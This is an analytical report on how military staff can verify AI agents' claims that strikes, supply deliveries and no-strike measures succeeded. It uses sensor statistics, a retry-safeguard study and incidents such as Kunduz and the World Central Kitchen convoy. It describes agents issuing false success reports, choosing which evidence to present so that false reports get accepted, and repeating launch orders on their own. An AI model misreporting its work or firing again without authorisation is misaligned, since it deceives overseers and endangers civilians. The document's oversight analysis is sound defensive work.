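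AI agents can make it riskier to act before confirmation because they plan so quickly. If an agent drafts three further missions based on each of 250 unconfirmed strikes, the staff have 750 plans that depend on reports nobody has checked. If one of those reports turns out to be false, someone has to find every plan that relied on it. The damage is small if the plans are still drafts, but much greater if other units have begun to carry them out.

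### Automated image analysis

Software can compare images taken before and after a strike far faster than a person can, but how much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a six-hour wait consists of two hours for a satellite to arrive, one for transmission, two for analysis and one for review and release. Instant analysis would cut the wait to four hours. At 42 strikes an hour, about 170 strikes would be unconfirmed at any moment instead of about 250.

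Software helps more when analysts are the bottleneck. In the earlier example, the backlog grew because 42 reports arrived each hour and analysts could clear only 30. If software could reliably settle 30 percent of the cases, the analysts would receive about 29 an hour and could just keep up. It could start with easy cases, such as a collapsed warehouse on open ground.

Software that assesses damage from images would have to be reliable on damage unlike that in its training images. xBD, a widely used public collection of before-and-after satellite images, covers natural disasters such as floods, wildfires and earthquakes. A burned house looks very different from a bunker with one small hole in its roof. Software that scores well on new pictures of a familiar disaster may do much worse on war damage, or on damage from a weapon absent from its training images. A headquarters should ask how accurate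 the software is on places and weapons that its developers left out of the training images.

The example below uses rates close to GPT-6 Astra's better result at judging images in the robot tests described earlier. These rates may not hold for judging strike damage.

Suppose AI agents report 1,000 targets destroyed, and 700 of those reports are true. Software that catches 80 percent of the false reports and accepts 95 percent of the true ones accepts 725 reports and sends 275 to analysts. The analysts can easily handle that load, about 11 reports an hour, but 60 of the accepted reports are false. If the damage is unfamiliar to the software and it catches only half of the false reports, it accepts 150 of them.

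The number of reports reaching the analysts then falls from 275 to 185. Anyone watching the queue would think the software was working better, although it is missing more than twice as many surviving targets. To detect this, analysts need to check a random sample of the reports the software has passed, using evidence from another kind of sensor where they can.

A faster check can make results worse if it is often wrong. In the version of Gaver and Jacobs' model where wide-area sensors did all the damage assessment, halving the sensors' search rate raised the number of enemy units destroyed from 14,200 to 15,400 and cut the weapons used per unit from 3.7 to 3.3. The sensors misjudged half the targets, so slower sensors put fewer dead units back on the target list. When the time per shot fell to 30 minutes, the faster sensors led to more kills, because the shooters had time to fire at the dead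 units on the list as well as the live ones.

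## Deciding whether to accept an agent-reported strike

A headquarters that receives dozens of "strike complete" entries an hour has to decide which ones other people may rely on. It could use an acceptance gate, a rule that blocks later steps until the evidence for a reported completion reaches a set level. No armed force appears to have published such a rule for AI agents, so the gate described here is adapted from US doctrine on reports made by people. It has no record of use in exercises or combat.

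### From "reported" to "accepted"

Each strike in the log has a state that shows how much the staff know about its result. The first four states follow the order in which evidence usually arrives, and the last three are verdicts.

| State | Evidence that admits a report | Who approves | What the staff may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | The agent's completion report, with the software reply or launch record behind it | Nobody, because the log takes every report | Send a sensor, or keep one on the target |
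| **Hit observed** | A sensor or person outside the agent's control saw the weapon strike the planned aimpoint | The intelligence analyst on duty | Ask for a closer look, draft plans that depend on the result |
| **Physical damage confirmed** | At least 95 percent confidence, from sources that do not share an error | Intelligence staff | Move cameras to other targets |
| **Function assessed** | Evidence of what the target can still do, with a minimum recovery time | Intelligence staff at the joint headquarters | Advise the commander, keep only the sensors that would detect a recovery |
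| **Accepted** | The completion condition holds | The commander, or an officer the commander has named | Take the target off the strike list, send forces that depend on the result |
| **Refused** | Good evidence that the effect did not occur | The same officer | Consider another strike |
| **Unknown** | Too little evidence by the deadline | Nobody, because the log sets it automatically | Look again, hold the forces back |

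The approvals follow the way US forces decide on a second strike, with the staff advising and the commander deciding.

Moving a camera to another target can remove the chance of finding an error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019), the edition before the 2021 instruction, tells joint forces to cancel a request for sensors once the assessment that needed it is complete, because sensors are scarce. If an agent's report counted as the assessment, forces would respond to a false report by sending away the drone that could have exposed the error.

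Taking a target off the strike list is even riskier, because it may never be looked at again. In the 2019 edition, even a joint force has limited power over a target's entry in the shared intelligence database, because the organisation responsible for the entry has the final say over changes, including in wartime. An agent should likewise be able to propose a change to the entry but not make it.

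An agent should never advance its own report toward acceptance. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists post-strike assessment among the tasks that AI can support, but states that commanders and analysts must remain accountable. The log should therefore name the person who gave each approval. However, any agent, observer or clerk should be able to put an accepted strike on hold immediately, because in the robot tests described earlier, an agent's admission of failure deserved more trust than its claim of success.

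A report can skip a state, such as confirmed damage, and still be accepted for a limited purpose. In the valley, the launcher's record shows that six rockets left at 03:41. The listening post heard the radar before the launch and hears nothing at 03:52. The crossing requires only radar silence, so the officer in charge can accept the strike for that purpose while the log still shows no confirmed damage. The ground team confirms the damage at 06:10, when it sees the snapped mast. The first acceptance covers only the crossing, so the return flight needs a separate decision.

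### Acting without confirmation

US doctrine already provides for acting on an estimated damage assessment before anyone has seen the damage. Staff may base the estimate on the mission report, the weapon's predicted effect, and the results of similar attacks. The 2021 edition of the instruction, unlike the 2019 edition, accepts the pace and timing of operations as a reason to make an estimate.

The estimate depends on test data. The 2019 edition limits the estimate to weapons in the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manual, which gives the chance that a weapon will damage a given type of target and how far from the aimpoint it tends to land. Analysts may refine those figures with recent combat data that one of the services has validated. The method suits a reliable weapon fired at a well-understood target.

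The estimate is labelled POSSIBLE however reliable the weapon is, because nobody has observed the damage. But POSSIBLE is defined as below 50 percent, and a weapon that destroys its target nine times in ten would count as PROBABLE by probability alone. A reader could badly underrate the strike if the log gave only the label, or might not realise that nobody has looked if it gave only "90 percent". The log could give both, in an entry such as "POSSIBLE, 90 percent by weapon data, target not observed".

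The commander decides where to accept the risk. In the instruction's example, a commander allows estimates for infrastructure but not for targets connected with weapons of mass destruction. Guidance can also specify weapons. For the valley, it might allow estimates for guided rockets against supply warehouses, but none for radars near a helicopter route. An estimate can also serve as the final assessment if the guidance permits that for the type of target and weapon. This makes sense for the fortieth warehouse in a depot, when no sensor is likely to be free and one surviving building changes little. If other forces depend on the result, a sensor observation should replace the estimate as soon as one is available.

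A rocket does the same damage whoever sent the launch order, so the manual's figures still apply to a strike that an AI agent reports, if the rockets flew. But the rule also requires confirmation that the attack took place, and doctrine accepts a mission report or a radio call from the aircraft as confirmation. An agent's report can be weaker evidence than a crew's, because a crew that reports releasing a bomb has just released it, while an agent that reports a launch may have seen only an acknowledgement of the order.

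The launcher's own record can close this gap. Without it, the estimate must account for the agent's errors. If one in five of the agent's launch reports is false, a reported launch of a weapon with a 90 percent chance of success has only a 72 percent chance of having caused damage (0.8 × 0.9). The staff would also not know which launches never happened.

No comparable manual seems to exist for agents, although the armed forces could start one. The joint group behind the weapons manual already collects strike logs and damage reports from the commands to check its figures. The same records could show how often each agent's reports were true. However, an agent's record could go out of date sooner than a weapon's, because a supplier can replace a language model overnight, while a rocket design may stay the same for years. The logs would also be useless if they contained agents' claims that nobody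 had verified, because each agent's reports would then be checked against its own claims.

For now, an estimate should not change an agent's report to "physical damage confirmed". The strike stays "unknown", but the commander may grant a waiver that allows named next steps.

### Forty reported strikes

Suppose AI agents report 40 successful strikes on easier missions, where 84 percent of their claims are true. One sensor then gets a clear view of every target. Like the sensor in the earlier calculation, it detects damage on 80 percent of damaged targets and wrongly reports damage on 10 percent of undamaged ones. A report moves to "physical damage confirmed" if confidence reaches 95 percent.

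| Group | Strikes | Target damaged | Target not damaged | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 40 | 33.6 | 6.4 | 84% |
| Sensor reports damage (passed) | 27.5 | 26.9 | 0.6 | 98% |
| Sensor reports no damage (held) | 12.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 54% |
| Held, then a second sensor reports damage | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 90% |
| Held, then a second sensor reports no damage | 6.5 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 21% |

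About 28 reports pass, and on average fewer than one of them is false. That is good enough for most purposes, but there is still almost an even chance that at least one is false. A plan that fails if a single target survives would need more evidence.

About 12 reports are held, and nearly 7 of those strikes damaged their targets, so a held strike is slightly more likely than not to have worked even though the sensor found no damage. The label PROBABLE would hide this, so the gate should use the percentage. If the staff immediately struck all 12 targets again, they would waste more than half of the second round of weapons.

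A second look from an independent sensor of the same quality splits the held cases into two groups. About six now have one report of damage and one of no damage, which leaves their chance of real damage at 90 percent, still below the threshold. For the other six or seven, that chance falls to 21 percent. Striking only those again would waste about one weapon in five on targets already damaged.

A second look with an ordinary sensor helps the staff choose targets for another strike, but it does not justify accepting any held report, whereas a look with a better sensor could. Suppose a low drone pass detects 95 percent of real damage and wrongly reports damage only 2 percent of the time. If it reports damage in a held case, the probability that the damage is real rises to 98 percent. If it reports no damage, the probability falls to 6 percent. It makes sense for the staff to save their best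 sensor for the held cases.

On harder missions, one report of damage from this sensor leaves confidence at only about 80 percent, so the gate would pass none of the 40 reports after one look. Staff who planned sensor time based on the easier missions would not have enough.

### A second strike and a second try

When a software tool returns an error, an agent often retries, which is harmless if the first attempt had no effect. The agent may treat a second launch order as the same kind of step, but that order is a new attack on a place that has changed since the first one. Rescuers may have arrived, or the launcher may have driven off and left a damaged truck behind.

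Staff therefore base a re-attack recommendation on what the enemy can still do, what the enemy intends and how soon the target could recover. A missing reply from the fire-control software provides none of this information. An agent with permission to retry a launch order could fire a second salvo that no one recommended.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (August 2026) tested a safeguard for the software side of this problem. Their agents, all running Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, did two office tasks in a simulator. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator sometimes lost the reply after an action had gone through, showed out-of-date records, completed only part of an action, or let another process change the data first.

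The baseline agent retried after an error without checking what had happened. Software around the other agent's tools checked whether the requested end state already held before allowing a retry. The check could return true, false or unknown. The software allowed a retry only after "false", and after "unknown" it waited and checked again.

| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate action, baseline | Runs with a duplicate action, checking first | Success, baseline | Success, checking first |
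|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first sharply reduced duplicate actions on both tasks, but the comparison favours it because the researchers told the baseline agent to retry without checking first and to leave out the key that lets a system recognise and discard a repeated request. A more sensible agent might have done better than this baseline. Each percentage comes from only 25 runs, and the drop in duplicates on the customer task narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance at low and medium fault levels.

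A separate test on the customer task suggests that checking mattered more than retrying. The baseline succeeded in about 58 percent of runs, the agent that checked before retrying in about 72 percent, and an agent that checked but never retried in about 80 percent. The gap between the last two may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to let an agent repeat a launch order on its own authority.

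Success rates can hide repeated actions. At the high fault level, every run with the check counted as a success, including the 20 percent in which the agent had repeated an action. A strike log that recorded only "radar destroyed" would similarly omit that the battery had fired a second time, putting people who live near the radar at risk again.

Mansoor and colleagues' check required the right invoice number and amount, because an entry can exist with its contents missing. Similarly, a crater at the right coordinates is weak evidence that a strike had its intended effect. Their software also returned "failure" if it ran out of checks with the answer still unknown. That may be acceptable for an invoice, which a clerk can look up later, but after a strike it could prompt a needless second attack. The gate therefore has to keep "unknown" separate from "refused". The researchers also wrote their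 checks by hand, and as in Wang's experiment, the software could usually read the true state.

### When there is no crater

A cyber attack may leave no visible trace, and the tool that carried it out may return only "command executed". US doctrine uses a change assessment for attacks that do no physical damage. Its basic categories are NO CHANGE, CHANGED, DESTROYED and UNKNOWN, with narrower ones for electronic data, such as DEGRADED and DISRUPTED. It uses the same confidence labels as assessments of physical damage.

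The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most of the measurable change may occur outside the target. Staff must therefore choose beforehand which other equipment, facilities or systems would reveal it. They can miss the critical sign if they have not studied the target fully or if they use the wrong sensors.

Suppose an AI agent reports that it disrupted the data link between a radar and a missile launcher at 04:00. Before the attack, staff could have recorded how much traffic the link normally carries and how often the launcher's crew use voice radio. If the crew start asking for target positions by voice at 04:01, the link has probably failed, although they may only be practising. If the traffic continues as usual, the agent may have attacked the wrong machine.

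Evidence from inside the network is weaker because the enemy controls the network. Defenders sometimes set up decoy computers that respond to an intruder like real ones. Inside a decoy, an agent's commands would appear to succeed. Even if the agent checked the end state, as Mansoor and colleagues recommend, the decoy would show the intended result. The staff could discover the mistake from the launcher crew's radio traffic.

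A table in the 2019 edition of the instruction required a battle damage assessment for cyber attacks that caused permanent damage or destruction, and made a report on a temporary disruption optional. The 2021 edition dropped the table. The distinction would have been a poor basis for deciding which agent-reported strikes to assess, because staff may have to assess an effect to find out whether it is permanent. Temporary effects also need the closest watching when other forces depend on them. Helicopter crews crossing during a 20-minute disruption need to know that it has begun and has not ended early.

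An estimate from weapon data can seldom replace missing confirmation of a cyber strike's effect, because a cyber tool built for one network usually has no long record of tests against similar targets. Retrying without knowing whether the first attempt worked is also risky, since a second intrusion may alert the defenders, who can then close the weakness that let the agent in.

### How the gate can fail

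An agent that chooses the evidence for its report can get a false report accepted without inventing anything. Military systems already combine targeting and damage assessment. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, as able to generate and rank target lists and to review damage assessment reports after an attack. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes AI that merges images, radar and heat signatures into a list of possible conclusions about a strike. An analyst who sees only the conclusions can't tell whether two of the sources shared an error.

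Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a person who approves a strike based on evidence an agent has selected is not exercising independent judgment. The paper compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the facts that suggest guilt but leaves out the video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor then brings charges in good faith. Davidovic does not think monitoring the agent in real time would solve this, because nobody can follow thousands of data streams and a second AI system would raise the same doubts.

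The argument concerns the choice of targets, which involves vast data and an open question. The question after a strike can be much narrower. If the staff named the listening post as the observer before the mission, and the post reports directly to an officer, the agent has little evidence to select. But the argument applies in full if the agent sends the drone, picks the frames and writes the summary. The log should then show every sensor the agent used and every result, including those it left out of the summary. Davidovic also recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. For example, ordinary software could enforce the gate by refusing to release the helicopters until the required fields contain reports from the named observers.

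Reviewers may also approve by habit. The best-known account of checks lapsing around a military AI system concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine and Local Call based their investigation, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army let officers adopt the program's lists early in the war without examining the intelligence behind them. One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Another, quoted by Common Dreams, said that staff at first "did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused" but later came to rely on it.

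Fortune (2024) also reports the investigation's claim that the army accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied to the Guardian that the list was one of confirmed operatives it could attack, and said its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for every target. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the army's systems. The press accounts are all based on one investigation, so their agreement does not corroborate its claims.

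The checks that lapsed in these accounts came before the strikes, but damage reviews could lapse in the same way. A reviewer who has approved 27 true reports will expect the next one to be true. At 20 seconds per report, a reviewer can finish 40 in about 13 minutes, but has time to read only the agents' summaries, not to open the images. A damage review also cannot make up for a failure to check the target before the strike, because clear evidence that a bomb hit the intended house would not reveal that the man inside was never a militant.

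A headquarters could test its reviewers by slipping reports with known errors into the queue and counting how many they catch. The software would have to remove those test reports before anyone could act on them. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the staff should treat reports they approve as unchecked.

An unconfirmed strike can be recorded as a success without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose cloud hides 10 of the 40 targets in the earlier example. If the staff count those 10 strikes as successes, they accept about 1.6 false reports on average from them, compared with about 0.5 from the 30 that the sensor checked. Unconfirmed strikes could be counted this way because a planning tool accepts only "yes" or "no", or because a deadline passes and the software moves the report forward. Any system that reads the log should therefore handle "unknown" as a separate value, and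 it should stop if it can't.

Waivers are harder to police because each one may be reasonable. On a night with 40 strikes an hour, a commander has good reason to accept estimates for warehouses. The next night the staff may add vehicle parks, and then radars. Each waiver also removes a check on how often the agent is wrong, so the staff may keep citing an error rate from before the model changed. Army Cyber Command's plan to reduce its agents' guardrails carries the same risk unless people keep measuring the results.

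Each waiver should name the type of target and weapon, the officer responsible and an expiry time. The staff should also keep checking a random sample of the waived strikes. If 16 percent of the agents' claims are false, a sample of 20 from 200 waived strikes has only a 3 percent chance of containing no false claim. If 5 percent are false, that chance rises to 36 percent, so a clean sample would not justify extending the waiver to a radar that helicopters have to fly past.

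## Confirming deliveries and deconfliction measures

Staff confirm a strike by looking at the target. When an AI agent reports that supplies have arrived, or that friendly aircraft will not fire on a clinic, the staff need to check what has reached the recipient or the aircraft. The best evidence of a delivery is the recipient's count of what arrived and a check that it works. A deconfliction measure is a step meant to keep forces from hitting friendly units, aircraft or protected sites. The best evidence for one is the information in the shooter's own system and what the crew know at the moment of firing.

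The sender's records are weak evidence that a delivery has arrived or that a deconfliction measure is in effect. When an agent receives "entry saved" from a no-strike database, the message shows only that one computer has stored the entry. The aircraft overhead may still be carrying yesterday's copy of the list, which lacks the new entry.

### From dispatch to use

Suppose an agent has to send 40 units of blood to a field hospital by drone. "Delivered" could refer to any of five stages.

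| Stage | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | The launch crew saw the drone leave with the box | The drone may crash or turn back |
| Arrival | The drone's position matches the hospital's | The box may have jammed in the release, or fallen outside the wall |
| Receipt | A named person at the hospital has the box | Some of the blood may be missing |
| Count | Hospital staff count 40 units | The blood may have become too warm |
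| Usability | A temperature recorder in the box shows that the blood stayed cold | The hospital may have run out of transfusion sets |

The drone's operators can plan its next flight once it has dropped the box, but a surgeon needs to know that the blood is usable. The agent's written completion condition should therefore name the delivery stage that must be confirmed. If there are five stages and each succeeds 95 percent of the time after the previous one has succeeded, only 77 percent of dispatched boxes will provide usable blood.

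An airdrop can be released as planned and still not reach the people it was meant for. In October 2014, US aircraft dropped weapons and medical supplies to Kurdish fighters in Kobani, a Syrian town that Islamic State was besieging. The US military first said that one bundle had drifted off course and that an air strike had destroyed it. After a video appeared online of Islamic State fighters with a bundle, the Pentagon said that a second one had gone astray and had probably reached the enemy. Only people on the ground could count how many bundles the Kurds had, because the aircraft's records could show only how many had been dropped.

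Recipients sometimes report the wrong quantity too. A tired nurse may sign for 40 units without opening the box, and a military unit that expects shortages may report fewer than it received. It helps to ask the hospital how many units it has before showing anyone the packing list, because someone who has already seen "40" on a form is likely to write it down.

### The Ukraine delivery records

The Pentagon recorded arms deliveries to Ukraine inconsistently because its guidance did not define "delivered". GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) examined the official database for equipment from US military stocks. By October 2023, the database listed 92 percent of the approved equipment, by value, as delivered. The agency in charge of the database considered equipment delivered only when Ukrainian officials took possession, but its handbook did not say so, and the military services entered deliveries at different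 points.

| Service | When it recorded a delivery |
|---|---|
| Army | When the equipment left an Army storage site, potentially weeks before it arrived |
| Navy | When the equipment reached a port overseas |
| Marine Corps | When staff at the border emailed to say that Ukrainian officials had it |
| Air Force | No standard method as of June 2023 |

The auditors compared the database with US European Command's list of urgent items still in transit. Of 135 entries, the database showed 71 as fully delivered while the command was still waiting for confirmation from the logistics hub in Poland. The auditors then asked the hub for receipts for 12 records on which the two sources disagreed. Hub staff could confirm a transfer in only four cases, and the quantity differed from the database in all four. They could not tell whether the equipment in the other eight had arrived.

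The 135 entries came from a list of undelivered items, and the auditors chose the 12 because the records conflicted, so these figures do not mean that half of all recorded deliveries were false. The database had no field for delivery dates, so nobody could use it to work out how many other entries were made early.

Officers advising Ukraine's armed forces told GAO that they had reliable information about what had arrived, although they admitted weaknesses in the audit trail. They may well have been right, but an AI agent that read only the official database would have lacked that information. It could have told a planner that missiles were in Ukraine while they were still at sea. The Pentagon also used the database to request money for replacements, so it risked spending that money before the originals were delivered.

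Equipment was not always ready to use when it arrived. The Washington Times (2024) reported that some weapons needed repairs before they could go into combat, because of poor maintenance and conditions at US Army warehouses in Europe. A count at the border would not have distinguished broken vehicles from working ones.

Once the equipment was in Ukraine, the Pentagon relied partly on Ukrainian officials' reports, because US officials could not visit most areas outside Kyiv. The Ukrainians reported the status of sensitive weapons by video call, email and text message, and scanned barcodes on some of the weapons. A barcode scan is better evidence than a statement alone because it ties the report to a particular item. But the recipient still chooses what to scan, and the Pentagon had not formally assessed how well the arrangement worked.

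By July 2026 the Pentagon had carried out four of the eight recommendations, according to GAO's tracking page. It had given the services a shared definition of delivery in June 2024, written down who does what, clarified which allegations of misuse to record, and produced a plan to track ordinary equipment such as vehicles and firearms. The four open recommendations include evaluating the monitoring in Ukraine and regularly checking the accuracy of delivery data. The auditors are not yet satisfied that anyone regularly tests whether the entries meet the new definition.

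### The deconfliction chain

Before a deconfliction measure can protect anyone, someone has to request it, a headquarters has to enter it, and the entry has to reach the units that could fire. Their weapons or aircraft then have to load it, and the crews have to know about it and obey it.

| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Request | The people to be protected confirm the location, vehicles and times |
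| Entry | A second person compares the database with the request |
| Distribution | Each unit that could fire returns the entry as it received it |
| Loading | The weapon or aircraft reports the version of the list it carries |
| Crew awareness | The crew name the protected sites near their target |
| Compliance | Someone outside the crew compares the aimpoint with the list before they fire |

If each step works 98 percent of the time when the previous one has worked, about 11 measures in 100 will fail at some step. An agent that handles the request and the entry could do both perfectly without detecting that a measure had failed at another step.

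### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

A US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed they were firing at a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. US Central Command's official inquiry is the *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

MSF had given US officials the right coordinates, and the hospital was correctly listed in the no-strike database, according to CENTCOM's summary. But the staff who planned the operation to retake Kunduz left the no-strike list out of the plan that was loaded onto the aircraft's computers. The Washington Times (2016) quotes the inquiry's finding that the list was "available but not considered". One operations officer recalled seeing a piece of paper with the hospital's coordinates at least two days before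 the attack.

This could still have been corrected later. General Votel explained in The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) that the aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops on the ground, without the no-strike list loaded. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that a communications system failed on the way, cutting the crew off from updates from several headquarters. The crew still sent the target's coordinates to Bagram, the main US base. The headquarters there knew the hospital's coordinates and had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that they matched, as The Washington Times (2015) reported, although ordinary software can make that comparison in a fraction of a second.

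Stopping the attack also took too long. According to the military's timeline, quoted by Red River Radio (2016), firing began at about 2:08, MSF started calling US officials at 2:19, and the attack ended at about 2:38. The warning took 19 minutes to pass through several levels of command. MSF says the attack lasted more than an hour.

Afterwards, US forces began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft in advance and gave MSF a direct line to their command centre in Afghanistan, according to CENTCOM. Loading the database early means the crew has it even if they take off in a hurry or their radio fails. It also makes the version number more important, because a clinic that opened yesterday will be missing from last week's copy.

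### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

Israeli drone strikes killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, a food charity, as they drove away from a warehouse in Gaza. The fullest public account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian armed forces, wrote it after interviewing Israeli officers and the charity and watching 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound. He could not compel anyone to give evidence.

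The charity had sent the Israeli liaison office a detailed request that included the vehicles, the route and photographs of the staff. The office approved it and passed it to Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza. Southern Command listed the movements in an annex that was sent separately, hours after the main order. As in Kunduz, distribution failed, and the details never reached the brigade or the drone operator.

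The brigade therefore could not identify the vehicles it was watching. A local guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air, and the brigade concluded that Hamas had seized the convoy. The charity's request had not mentioned armed guards. The logos on the vehicles' roofs did not show up on the drone's camera at night. An operator later mistook an object in an aid worker's hands for a gun.

A second measure, an order against further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night, did reach the brigade. The division commander gave it when he refused a request from the brigade's officers to attack the vehicles outside the warehouse, and the brigade commander passed it to the chief of staff. But once the charity's vehicles had left the warehouse, the brigade staff decided the situation had changed and they could attack. Ynetnews' *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid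 workers in Gaza* reports that the operators considered the aid mission over when the trucks entered the warehouses.

If asked, the brigade would have confirmed that it had the order, but the order had no clear end. A restriction that lasted until the aid workers reported reaching their accommodation would have covered the drive on which they died. After the first strike, the brigade also broke its own rules by firing on the second and third vehicles without identifying them again.

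An emergency call could hardly have stopped the attack, because all three strikes came between 23:09 and 23:13. The liaison office had been trying to contact the convoy about the gunmen. It eventually reached the charity's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a worker in Gaza. According to DFAT's report, these exchanges seem to have continued after the attack, so the liaison office apparently did not know about the strikes. Binskin recommended reliable real-time communications, markings visible at night, and sharing the aid vehicles' GPS positions with the army.

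In August 2026, Israeli military prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) acknowledges serious failures in how officers concluded that Hamas was in the vehicles. It omits the failure to pass the plan down, so a staff that relied only on this latest official statement would miss the step that most needs fixing. It also mentions that the vehicles left the agreed route, but Binskin found that the decision to attack came before they turned south.

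World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the Israeli account and says that the army knew the team's movements and identities in advance and could clearly see its marked vehicles. In DFAT (2026), a joint statement with Canada and Britain, Australia said the three countries had pressed Israel for more than two years to hold those responsible to account. The dispute is partly about what "the army" knew, because the liaison office certainly knew the plan but Israeli investigators found that the brigade did not have its details. A stored copy of the data on the brigade's screens at 23:09 would be much better evidence of whether the brigade had those details than anyone's memory.

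### Minab, 28 February 2026

At least one US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, and a letter from senators demanding the full investigation cites reports of at least 175 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

The government has still not published an official account of the cause. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. The explanations below come from press reports that rely mostly on unnamed officials, so a published investigation could change them.

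The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) reported in March that investigators did not yet fully understand how outdated target data had reached Central Command. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, where the building remained a naval facility. If that is right, the information stopped even earlier than in Kunduz or Gaza, because the correction never entered the database that planners used.

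Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, describes another failure. Sources told CNN that senior commanders, who wanted targets quickly at the start of the war, had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Both accounts could be true, since commanders might never have seen the note about the school and still have ignored a general warning about old data. The two failures need different remedies, because linking the databases would deliver the analyst's note but would not stop a commander from dismissing a warning.

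The role of AI is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials and others who blame the people who built the target lists, and suggests that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake. That depends on what data the AI had. A system that used only the target database would have identified the site as a naval facility, as the planners did. Palantir, whose software the military used for targeting, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India.

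The follow-up to the strike also matters for preventing another one. Cohen reports that the first two phases of damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, a wider review of all the intelligence. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced it, while other sources said both could have gone ahead. Central Command also limited the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although the sources thought the material could help commanders who were still approving strikes.

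### An ally's air defences over Kuwait

The shooter may belong to another country. According to US Central Command, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, and all six crew members survived. The command's announcement left the cause to an investigation, so it does not establish which step in the chain, if any, caused the losses.

A check may have to include allied systems as well as American ones. An agent that confirmed a flight plan in every American system would not have learned what a Kuwaiti crew could see. The confirmation has to come from the allied battery, in a format that both countries' software can read.

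### Why a quiet night proves little

If nobody attacks a protected clinic, the deconfliction measure may have worked, or nobody may have come close to firing at it. Suppose an unprotected clinic has a one in 1,000 chance each night of being hit by friendly forces. It would have a 97 percent chance of getting through a month unharmed, and a 69 percent chance of getting through a year. An agent that reports "no incidents, measure effective" after a month therefore has almost no evidence that the measure was effective.

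The staff can learn more by testing the measure. They ask the shooter's system whether it would allow fire at various places and times. The correct answer should sometimes be "yes", because otherwise a system that refused everything would pass.

| Test query | Right answer | What a wrong answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Refuse | The entry is missing or has the wrong coordinates |
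| An unprotected building 400 metres away | Allow, subject to the usual checks | The protected area is too large, or the system refuses everything |
| A convoy's escort vehicles after they have left the warehouse | Refuse | The measure ends before the people are safe |
| An empty road after the convoy has reported its safe return | Allow, subject to the usual checks | An old restriction is still in force |

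The queries have to run on the data the weapon or aircraft is carrying. A test of the central database would have passed in Kunduz. The staff also need to disable firing and keep the queries out of the target system, since a test mistaken for a fire request could cause the attack it is meant to prevent.

Crews also need a test, because they may have the right file on board without knowing what it contains. An officer could ask them to name the protected sites within five kilometres of their target, without reading out the list first.

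These queries cannot find a site that nobody has listed. To find such sites, the staff could compare the target list with public maps of schools and hospitals, a check that might have flagged the building in Minab. Public maps contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a person should review any match again before a strike rather than have the target removed automatically.

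### When entries should expire

A restriction may no longer protect anyone once a convoy finishes its journey or a clinic moves. If old restrictions pile up, crews may get used to overriding them. Every restriction should therefore have an end date, but what happens on that date should depend on whether it would be worse to lift a restriction that is still needed or to keep one that isn't.

A restriction protecting a convoy can end when its passengers report that they are safe. If the expected time passes without a report, the restriction should stay in force while someone tries to reach them. A hospital should likewise stay listed as protected until someone has checked the site, because its patients should not lose protection when a clerk misses a deadline.

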